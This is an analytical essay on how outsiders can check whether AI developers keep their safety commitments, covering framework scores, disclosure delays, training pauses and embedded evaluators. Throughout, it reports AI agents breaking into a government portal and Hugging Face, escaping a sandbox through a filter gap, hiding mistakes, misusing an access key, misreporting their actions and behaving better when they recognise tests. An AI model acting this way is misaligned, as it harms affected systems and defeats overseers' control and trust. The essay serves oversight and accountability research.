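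OpenAI's ranking shows how much a careful review can miss. The Future of Life Institute ranked the company first for risk assessment because it ran the broadest set of tests and used a variety of outside testers. By the time the reviewers stopped collecting evidence, agents in OpenAI's training had already reached the internet, but the reviewers had no way of knowing. The danger came from how OpenAI ran one of its tests, which a grade for the range of tests did not cover.

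### When good writing earns a good score

A framework is the easiest part of a safety programme to improve. A typical developer in SaferAI's study could raise its score from 18% to 54% by copying the best paragraphs from its rivals' frameworks, without hiring a tester or delaying a model. Stelling and colleagues suggest that closing this gap could make AI substantially safer if better frameworks correlate with lower risk, but scoring a framework's text cannot show whether they do.

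A developer could get credit for having a capability threshold even if it set the threshold so high that no dangerous model would ever cross it. It could also break its own promises. For example, xAI had committed to sharing test results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual document reporting them.

The wording of companies' frameworks probably explains some of the differences between rankings. SaferAI put Meta (21%) just above Google DeepMind (20%) because Meta's framework described specific threats and made more detailed promises about monitoring after release. Google DeepMind relied more on phrases that left it free to decide later. AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

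A company's rules about staff who raise concerns can also differ from what it does. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it. They could do this only because the dispute had become public.

Scoring a framework's text is still useful, because staff can't hold their managers to a vague framework and a court can't enforce one. Publishing the reasons for every mark, as SaferAI does, also lets a company see exactly which provision it lacks. A low score is good evidence that outsiders have no firm promise to rely on, but someone still has to check whether a company with a high score keeps the promises it has made.

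### Better indicators

None of the three studies systematically measures whether a rule changed a decision, which was the weakest step in the invented calculation. A developer could measure this by recording its plans for a model before testing starts, then reporting how often a bad result changed them. OpenAI's choice not to release GPT-6.1 Astra would count as one reversed decision. A company could raise this count by proposing reckless plans and then cancelling them, so it should also report every failed test after which it went ahead. If it changed its plans after five of ten failed tests, its figure for "leaders act" is 0.5.

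Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, are much more common than disasters and so provide more data. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (September 2026) set out a procedure for publishing them and came with six reports. These included cases of models that hid their mistakes and a model that used somebody's exposed access key without permission. Any employee can flag a case, and safety staff investigate it and decide whether to make it public. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a little more work within twelve, but has set no timetable for complex ones. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face attack would have counted as complex,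 so neither target would have applied to the most serious incident the company has had.

The number of near misses is hard to interpret by itself, because more reports may mean more danger or staff who are more willing to speak up. OpenAI warned that its six cases do not show how often its models misbehave. Knowing how many runs the company searched to find them would help, as would knowing what share of incidents it noticed before an outsider did. Hugging Face noticed the July intrusion first, while OpenAI found the breach of Australia's Medicare system itself. If the share of incidents that OpenAI noticed first rose, that would suggest its monitoring was improving.

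Resources are easier to count. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that companies gave their trust and safety teams adequate resources or real authority, and found it only at Google and Inflection. A stronger indicator would compare the staff and computing power a company promised to safety work with what it delivered, especially in the weeks before a major release, when product teams most want those resources. Tracking these figures would warn outsiders before any incident if, for example, OpenAI quietly cut the share of computing power it uses for monitoring while its models became more capable.

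Drills can test both the staff and the emergency controls. A security team could plant a false but realistic alert in a training run, without warning the on-call staff, and time how long they take to pause the run. OpenAI could test its staff against its 30-minute limit for ruling out a severe alert. A drill might also have revealed the fault in the kill switch that failed on 20 September.

The main advantage of drills is that a company can run many of them. After 20 successes in a row, the failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. About 300 successes in a row bring that limit below 1%, and a company could run that many automated drills in a few months. It could also give a new stopping rule to a randomly chosen half of its teams and compare them with the rest, a fair comparison that is impossible with real catastrophes. The results would be misleading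 if staff learned to recognise the drills, or if a real emergency looked nothing like them.

### From incident to disclosure: the Medicare portal

The time a developer takes to report an incident is one of the few indicators that outsiders can already calculate. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs one case from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the Australian government released in November 2026. An OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into the Medicare portal. The table uses Australian dates, which put the breach early on 19 June, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

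| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 at most |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team reads the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
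| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

The total delay combines several failures. For up to 54 days, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done, and it found out only by searching through billions of past training and test runs. That was a failure of monitoring. OpenAI then waited at least 29 days to tell the agency, which it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its email then went unread for almost 36 hours. The government was responsible for the final delay, before the prime minister's office heard.

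The delay after discovery shows most clearly how willing the company was to disclose. It also left the weakness open for anyone else to use for more than a month after OpenAI had recorded it. The agency took the portal down only four days after reading the email. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have handled its response better. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that it was "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

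Telling the victim and telling the public should be timed separately. A victim can fix a weakness as soon as it hears about it, but early publication could help attackers find the weakness. The Australian agency's security chief said in a message that he would ask OpenAI not to publicise the breach without mutual agreement, so the company did not fully control when the public found out.

OpenAI was also slow to disclose less serious cases. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates between 25 May and 9 August for incidents that the company published on 16 September, a delay of 38 to 114 days. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI had also reported incidents months late, and that the industry had no common standard for disclosure. Until the industry has such a standard,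 a company that publishes everything slowly may look worse than one that publishes only the cases it handled well.

A company's average delay in discovering incidents can mislead even when reported honestly, because searching more thoroughly can raise it. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI is now reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. If OpenAI finds an incident from that month a year after it happened, its average delay will rise. Grouping incidents by the month they happened would deal with this. A company could then show that it caught, say, 40% of the incidents from June within a week but 80% of those from December, and revise both figures as it discovered older cases.

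## Do companies keep their own rules when it costs them?

A developer that catches an incident within a week still has to decide whether to stop, which may mean giving up a product launch. A fair test of whether it keeps its rules at such a moment needs a rule that the company wrote in advance and would break by going ahead. Following the rule must mean giving up something real, such as a release date or a lead over a rival. Outsiders must also be able to see what the company chose and the result that triggered the rule.

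Few cases meet all of these conditions. Many frameworks contain little that could constrain a company, which is partly why Stelling and colleagues gave them such low scores. A company that expects a rule to work against its interests can also change the rule before it applies, so that it never breaks the rule.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised that it "will not train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. If a model needed stronger security than the company had, Anthropic would pause training any model at least as capable until that security was in place.

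A footnote to this pledge let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival crossed the same capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. The February 2026 rewrite moved the reference to rivals from the footnote into the main condition.

| | Policy of May 2025 | Policy since February 2026 |
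|---|---|---|
| What leads to a delay | Any model that needs safeguards Anthropic does not have | A model past the automated research threshold |
| How rivals affect the promise | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival goes ahead without them | Anthropic must delay only if it is clearly ahead, or if all rivals at that level can show strong safeguards |
| How long the delay lasts | Until the safeguards are in place | If Anthropic is ahead, only while it believes its lead is significant |

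Anthropic pointed to less careful rivals. It also argued that governments had done little to bind other developers, and that no company could meet the highest security standards without government help. It kept its more ambitious safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry.

These are serious reasons, but they were just as available in 2023, when Anthropic first made the promise. By 2026, keeping it was likely to cost more, because the company was finding it harder to rule out that its newest model had crossed a research threshold. Anthropic did not break the pledge, because it replaced it before any model had forced a pause. A company that always did this could comply with every pledge without ever having to pause.

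Anthropic did keep a burdensome rule in May 2025. It could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people make chemical or biological weapons, so it switched on the stronger protections that its policy required. It did this without a public incident forcing it to, and while its rivals were releasing models. But the rule required safeguards rather than a halt, and Anthropic released the model the same day. About a week earlier, it had also narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against some insiders with access to its systems.

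### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 has a similar exception. OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

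The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but it lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards almost to that developer's level. If a rival's safeguards stop half of all attempts at misuse, OpenAI could reduce the share its own safeguards stop from 90% to a little over 50%. If the rival then cut its figure to 30%, OpenAI could lower its own again, provided it still judged the added risk to be small.

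That judgement is easier to defend for misuse than for loss of control. A criminal who can already use a rival's unguarded model gains little from a second one, but a model that acts outside its developer's control adds to the danger however badly other companies behave. If two models each have an independent 5% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.95², or almost 10%.

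There is no public sign that OpenAI has used the clause. It still matters because it lets managers who want to go ahead look for a reckless rival instead of arguing that their own model is safe.

### Narrow readings and late reports

Companies have also left a rule in place but decided that it did not apply. Gallagher, whose group, the Midas Project, campaigns on AI companies' broken promises, describes several cases.

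The clearest case involves xAI, because its rule set a numerical limit. In August 2025 xAI published a framework under which it would not release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The company said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. The rule, the score and the release were all public, and xAI probably had only a modest amount to lose by obeying, since this was a specialised model and not its flagship.

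In February 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as "High" in cyber capability. Gallagher argues that this classification should have triggered safeguards against the model acting on its own against people's wishes. OpenAI replied that the wording of its framework was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It admitted that it had no robust way to measure that ability, so on its reading the safeguards depended on a finding it could not reliably make. Two outside critics, Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear. No independent body had the authority to settle the question before release.

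A promise to publish safety reports should be easier to keep than a promise to pause, because a report costs far less. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its first safety document for the model about three weeks later. On 12 February 2026 it released an update to its "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first told Gallagher's group that the evaluations of the older model applied, and later said that Google had run additional ones. A week after the release, Google published a document for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggested that the updated Deep Think had been running on a new model from the start.

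Google may have done all the necessary tests on time, so this is stronger evidence that it put a launch date ahead of disclosure than it is evidence of danger. But if a company delays an inexpensive report when a launch is due, outsiders have little reason to expect it to accept a halt that would cost it much more.

### The computing power promised to Superalignment

A company can fail to deliver promised resources without announcing a change. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to its new Superalignment team, over four years. Spread evenly, that was 5% of the July 2023 total each year, which would be only 1.25% of the company's computing power once that had grown fourfold.

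In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and had never come close to providing 20%. Jan Leike also said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team that month and said other teams would continue its work.

More than three of the four years remained, so OpenAI could have argued that it was not yet late. But it had not published a schedule or reported how much the team received, and outsiders learned of the shortfall only from people who had left or were willing to talk to a journalist. The promise would have been a useful test if OpenAI had published that amount every quarter.

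### What companies stopped in 2026

There is also good evidence that companies do keep their own rules. In the ten weeks after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, OpenAI and Anthropic halted several kinds of work.

| What stopped | When and for how long | What came before it | What could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks; announced on 18 August | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might have reached the Critical cyber level | Smaller training runs and tests |
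| OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning | On hold until 28 August | The same | Smaller training runs and tests |
| Anthropic's external cyber evaluations and its higher-risk training environments | Several weeks; announced on 31 August | Break-ins by its own models during tests | Training in other environments |
| OpenAI's training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | Until 1 October, 11 days after the incident | An agent in training reached the internet on 20 September | Less capable models, and use without tools |
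| OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled on 28 September | Poor results in internal tests | Work on the underlying model |

In July, right after the attack, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It then decided case by case what could resume. In August it paused training for two weeks and used the time to strengthen its test environments and extend its monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls the pause the first time that OpenAI had halted any part of its development over safety. OpenAI says the new standards have brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figures.

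A written rule had some influence in August. On 7 August OpenAI judged that Astra might have reached its framework's Critical level, and it then required monitoring whenever the model used tools. Many Astra workloads stayed paused until staff had moved them to more secure systems. But the framework did not specify a two-week pause, and OpenAI said it needed to go beyond the framework, which it had begun to rewrite, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports. The timing also suggests that OpenAI relied on fresh judgement and not only on the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) formally placed the model at the Critical level on 1 September, four days after the largest run had restarted, and also declared its safeguards good enough for release.

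Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so the company had even less of a rule to follow when it halted its cyber evaluations and riskier environments.

### The September pause and its end

OpenAI's September pause is the closest example of a company obeying something it had written down. The agent was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filter and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case for the run had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. Staff stopped the run when that assumption proved false.

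OpenAI staff did not stop the run quickly. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run ended about two and a half hours later. The automatic kill switch failed during this run. If OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a severe alert applied, staff exceeded it by about two hours.

OpenAI decided on the wider pause separately. It announced the pause on 25 September and said it would last until staff had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system against further attacks. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed training and internal use on 1 October. OpenAI announced the resumption on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after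 security overhaul* (2026). The 11 days in the Tribune's headline are counted from the incident, so the wider pause may have lasted only about a week.

The pause was short but seems to have been useful. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its training systems, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had a limited connection to the internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company's ban on internet access during frontier training will last until it has adequate safeguards. OpenAI also said it would not resume training the model that had escaped. But OpenAI itself set the conditions for ending the pause and judged that it had met them.

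### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, testers found that the model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks, but that it sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when this could be unsafe, and gave less reliable accounts of what it had done. It was not the model involved in the September escape.

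This is the best evidence among the stops that internal testing can change a decision, because OpenAI found the problem in testing before any customer had the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet" the company's bar, but OpenAI has not published a passing score. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether managers applied a standard set in advance or decided after seeing the results.

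The cost is also uncertain. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, so it still had a leading model to sell, and it can use the work on GPT-6.1 Astra in later versions. Customers would have disliked an agent that exceeded its instructions and misreported what it had done, so a careful company with no interest in public safety might also have held the model back.

### Why they stopped

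OpenAI says both the pauses and the shelving happened because its models needed more time to meet its safety standards. Its staff's behaviour gives this some support. In June, they traced an alert to a test and let the test continue. In September, when they had a new procedure and a safety case, they responded to an alert by stopping the run the same day.

The dates suggest that the Hugging Face attack, rather than OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, prompted the company's safety pauses. OpenAI has had the framework since December 2023, but it went more than two and a half years without a safety pause, then made several within weeks of the attack. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a source who said the attack had started a broader shift in how AI companies thought about scaling safely. However, no OpenAI model had reached the Critical level before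 Astra, so the framework's strictest rule had never applied.

An attack also both embarrasses the company and teaches its staff something they did not know about their models. OpenAI stopped the September run five days before it told the public about the escape, so public anger cannot have been the cause. But the company was already under scrutiny, and its managers must have expected that the escape would come out. An earlier delay shows that outside pressure can work without a public disaster. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI postponed GPT-5.6 for weeks when the US government raised concerns about cyber risks (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*).

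OpenAI could not have relied on its rivals to wait while it stopped, though it would have lost no ground if they had. Anthropic did halt some of its work in the same summer, and several rival leaders endorsed a slowdown in September, but there is no public sign that Google, Meta or xAI halted comparable training. In August OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was still telling reporters that companies needed to start building tools to coordinate their pace.

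The pauses were a small sacrifice mainly because they were short. If major models appear about every 110 days, a two-week pause takes up 13% of the time between releases. OpenAI also had its own reasons to repair its test systems, since the agents had attacked its network as well as Hugging Face's. The attack is therefore the most likely reason OpenAI began pausing work at all, while its new procedures probably helped it act faster in September than in June. This evidence does not show that OpenAI would accept a delay of several months to benefit people outside the company.

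### What would settle the question

The record lacks a case in which a company stopped work at a significant loss because its existing rule required it, before any incident and while a close rival pressed ahead. Suppose a developer has publicly promised to halt training if a model can break into well-defended systems without help. In March, before anything has gone wrong, a test shows that its model can do this, and the developer publishes the result and halts training. A rival releases an equally capable model in April, but in June the developer is still waiting for its safeguards. Its decision could not be explained by embarrassment over an incident, a small loss from stopping, or a pause shared with rivals. It would be equally informative if the developer instead rewrote its rule in April.

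Anthropic's current policy is unlikely to test whether a company will stop when stopping puts it at a disadvantage, because the policy lifts the duty to stop if a close rival is careless. OpenAI's 2025 framework is more likely to provide a test, because it requires a halt at the Critical level. But its clause on rivals could let OpenAI resume with weaker safeguards, and OpenAI set out to rewrite the whole document in August. The test will remain possible only if the new version keeps the duty to halt and applies it whatever rivals do.

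## Can outsiders check what a company says?

When a developer promises to halt at a dangerous level of ability, its own staff usually decide whether a model has reached that level. Customers, legislators and rivals read a summary and have to trust it. Third-party evaluators, outside organisations that assess a developer's models or safety practices, are supposed to give them a better reason to believe that summary. Until recently, these evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release.

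### What a test of the finished model misses

Apollo Research studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the danger arose during development. A model in internal use could also do harm long before its release, for instance by tampering with its successor's training.

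The danger depends on the company's procedures as well as on the model. Two developers could run identical models, one monitoring every run and the other only some, and an outsider who received only the models would report the same result for both. METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, 15 days before the attack in which that model took part. OpenAI had given METR the model, a second version without the usual restrictions, the model's raw written reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire. METR would not have learned from any of these about the message board that agents were already using inside OpenAI's own tests.

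Some models can also detect when they are being tested and behave better as a result, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, put the rate at 1% to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. These are different models, so the rise is only rough evidence of a trend. He also described a more direct test, in which removing a model's awareness of the evaluation increased its covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it. OpenAI later reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

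Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those. It then misbehaves in 10% of the remaining tests, so the testers measure a rate of 2%, a fifth of the true rate.

Testers may also run out of time. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI said its own outside testers had confirmed that the safeguards blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified, but the public had only the company's word for this.

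### What an embedded evaluator adds

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with almost the same access as an employee. It can examine a model during training, read the records of what went wrong and ask staff why they carried on. It therefore assesses the company as well as its models, whereas OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defined outside assessments as evaluations of models.

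Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) describes what outsiders could learn from a training run. They could test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through. A model may show a bad tendency early in training and learn to conceal it later, so a tester with only the final copy would find nothing.

Outsiders could also inspect the training data, including the tasks, the scoring and the model's attempts. This would show whether training had rewarded deception, and whether the cause was one faulty dataset or a slight pressure across hundreds of tasks. A faulty dataset is much easier to fix, and Apollo worries that a developer's staff, who are usually in a hurry, will be too ready to conclude that it is the cause.

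The evaluators would also need a log of how staff responded to problems during training, because individually sensible fixes can add up to a bad result. For example, if staff see alarming reasoning in the model's written output, they may train it on examples with better-looking reasoning. After enough rounds, the model may have learned only to make its reasoning look acceptable.

This arrangement also helps developers. A developer can't prove a claim about its training without revealing trade secrets, but an evaluator can read the secrets and publish only a conclusion. Apollo also expects little delay to releases, since evaluators can work during training.

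Some secrets are easier to protect than others. Training data is valuable mainly in bulk, so a company can protect it by having evaluators work on the company's computers and limiting what they download. An idea for a better algorithm may fit in a sentence, so download limits don't protect it once an evaluator has read it. The company has to rely on a confidentiality agreement or refuse to share the idea.

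Apollo wants to do this work, so it has a stake in the argument. It also admits that nobody has yet seen a model scheming consistently outside an experiment, which leaves evaluators unsure what to test for even with perfect access. The Frontier Model Forum is more cautious, saying that outside assessments can complement a company's own safety processes but not replace them.

More time would help in any case. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, or at most 18 working days between them. Six people working for four months would have about 500. The researchers handed much of their analysis to AI agents, which by their own account had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

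### The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic promised in Amodei's September essay to admit embedded evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) that a team from METR had started work. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

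| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have them | Differs by assessor; can include unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems |
| Staffing | Six METR employees with company computers and office space | Six people from Apollo; reports give no numbers for the others |
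| Duration | Began by October 2026; reports give no end date | A four-month pilot for Apollo |
| Funding | METR takes no payment for evaluations | METR takes none; reports give no fees for the others |
| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto over findings | Apollo will publish two reports; Goodfire will publish some lessons but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Redactions | Only in narrow categories fixed in advance; METR may dispute them publicly | OpenAI may remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo may explain the effect |
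| Exclusions | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | For Apollo, anything OpenAI withholds because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property |

METR's right to publish at Anthropic differs greatly from how evaluators used to work. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol before METR could publish it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), any participating company could have withdrawn partway through. The companies could also remove non-public information about themselves, and METR told readers only when it judged a removal highly relevant to its conclusions.

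NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, describes three tiers of outside evaluator. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR, so far the only evaluator in the top tier, has similar publication rights as well as employee-like access.

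Excluding model architecture could matter a great deal, because a design change can make a model's reasoning harder to read, as The Information reported of OpenAI's Astra. An evaluator who could not see such a design might notice that monitors were catching less but be unable to tell why. One person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that disputes arise because the same information can be both valuable intellectual property and relevant to a model's risks.

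Anthropic compares its system to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). But a bank examiner works for a regulator that can give the bank orders, while METR can publish a warning but has to rely on someone else to stop the training run.

### Apollo's four claims and the rules on interviews

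At OpenAI, Apollo is looking for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the controls on itself or its successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces the four claims it will test:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their controls.
2. Strong tests, including red-teaming, do not lead models to do so.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
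4. The reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable.

If the fourth claim is false, the evidence for the others is also weaker, because a model could have planned something that nobody could see.

The claim about internal use is hard to establish with partial access. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods. If Apollo could examine a quarter of OpenAI's internal activity, and models had attempted subversion twice at unrelated times, there would be a 56% chance (0.75²) that both attempts fell outside its view. Apollo could then honestly report that it had found no attempts.

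Interviews could fill some of the gaps. Apollo can suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI selects those who may discuss confidential matters with Apollo. Formal conversations have to go on record, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Apollo may publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

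For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. If the logs prove this, Apollo can publish it. If the logs are missing and OpenAI declines to confirm the account, Apollo can tell readers only that OpenAI declined and how this limits Apollo's conclusions, so readers would not learn what the unresolved issue was.

Employees may also hold back what they know. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, colleagues reportedly became afraid to talk to outsiders. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would help employees speak openly more than on-the-record conversations would.

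Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work is essential. That right should stop OpenAI from presenting a narrow result as a general clearance, though it will not strengthen a weak assessment.

### Has OpenAI kept Altman's pledge?

Altman promised access like an employee's, but the terms OpenAI has published so far do not provide it. Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the agreements because no law required them. He points out that OpenAI's announcement presents them as part of its commitments under the White House Accord and does not mention what Altman said in September. The Accord's standard of independent assessment is easier to meet than a promise of employee-like access.

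The assessors' own descriptions support this reading. Apollo calls its project a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations, and Transluce said at the start that its work was not comparable to having an employee's access. METR had proposed in October that outside researchers ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, found that OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote of its own that METR's assessment will be less expansive than METR had proposed.

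The disagreement became public in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was interpreting the assessment as covering only one part of a model's training. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that this could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models would act against people, or whether safeguards would detect it if they did. Nightingale, an AI safety non-profit, predicted in a memo that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

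Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. According to Infobae, he said the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run to date, transcripts, monitoring systems and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence the decision in public while talks continued.

Neither side has named a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders cannot tell exactly where the limit is. Both accounts may be accurate. OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run is important to examine, but it is only one part of how the company trains and uses its models, and two of Apollo's four claims concern what happens outside training. Chen's reply is a reason to wait for the final terms, but not to think that Altman's pledge has already been met.

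### What evaluators have published

Evaluators have found weaknesses when companies gave them access. In a three-week exercise listed in METR's *Updates*, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. They published the results on 22 October. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March also found new vulnerabilities.

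METR also published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report, on misaligned models in high-stakes settings (20 October) and on automated research (5 November). METR was already producing such reviews before it had employee-like access, and they depended heavily on what the company supplied. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers Anthropic's February report, notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

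Neither embedded arrangement appears to have produced a full assessment by early December 2026, and no source gives a date for Apollo's reports. It is too early to tell whether embedded evaluators find problems that earlier reviews would have missed, or whether a company will change a plan because of them.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluator?

Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no shares in the company they assess and do not depend on it, financially or operationally. METR comes fairly close. METR's *Featured Research* states that the organization accepts no compensation for its evaluations, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But METR relies on companies for the access and free use of models that its work requires. A developer angered by an evaluator's report could deny the evaluator access to its next model, even if the evaluator has plenty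 of money.

Accenture, the consulting firm, has a more obvious conflict of interest. Its AI business, Faculty, is working with Anthropic on an arrangement to test whether models behave as intended. Accenture also sells Claude-based services to other companies. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. A damaging report about Claude would therefore hurt a product Accenture is trying to sell. Faculty's staff may still do honest and competent work, but Accenture is not independent of Anthropic in the sense Anthropic itself describes.

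There are similar doubts about Goodfire's independence from OpenAI. Goodfire develops tools for looking inside models, and OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

The evaluators have tried to set standards for themselves. METR staff contributed to AEF-1, a standard that covers independence, access and transparency, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or refute a developer's specific safety claims and publish the result. It warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence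 on decisions.

AVERI, an auditing institute that Brundage launched in January 2026, has a framework for rating how much confidence an audit deserves. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the framework defines four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks designed to withstand deception by the company. A common scale would make it harder for a developer to describe a brief review and a deep one in the same words. It would not change who hires the reviewer, and Anthropic and OpenAI both still choose their own.

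### The experiment with auditors in Gujarat

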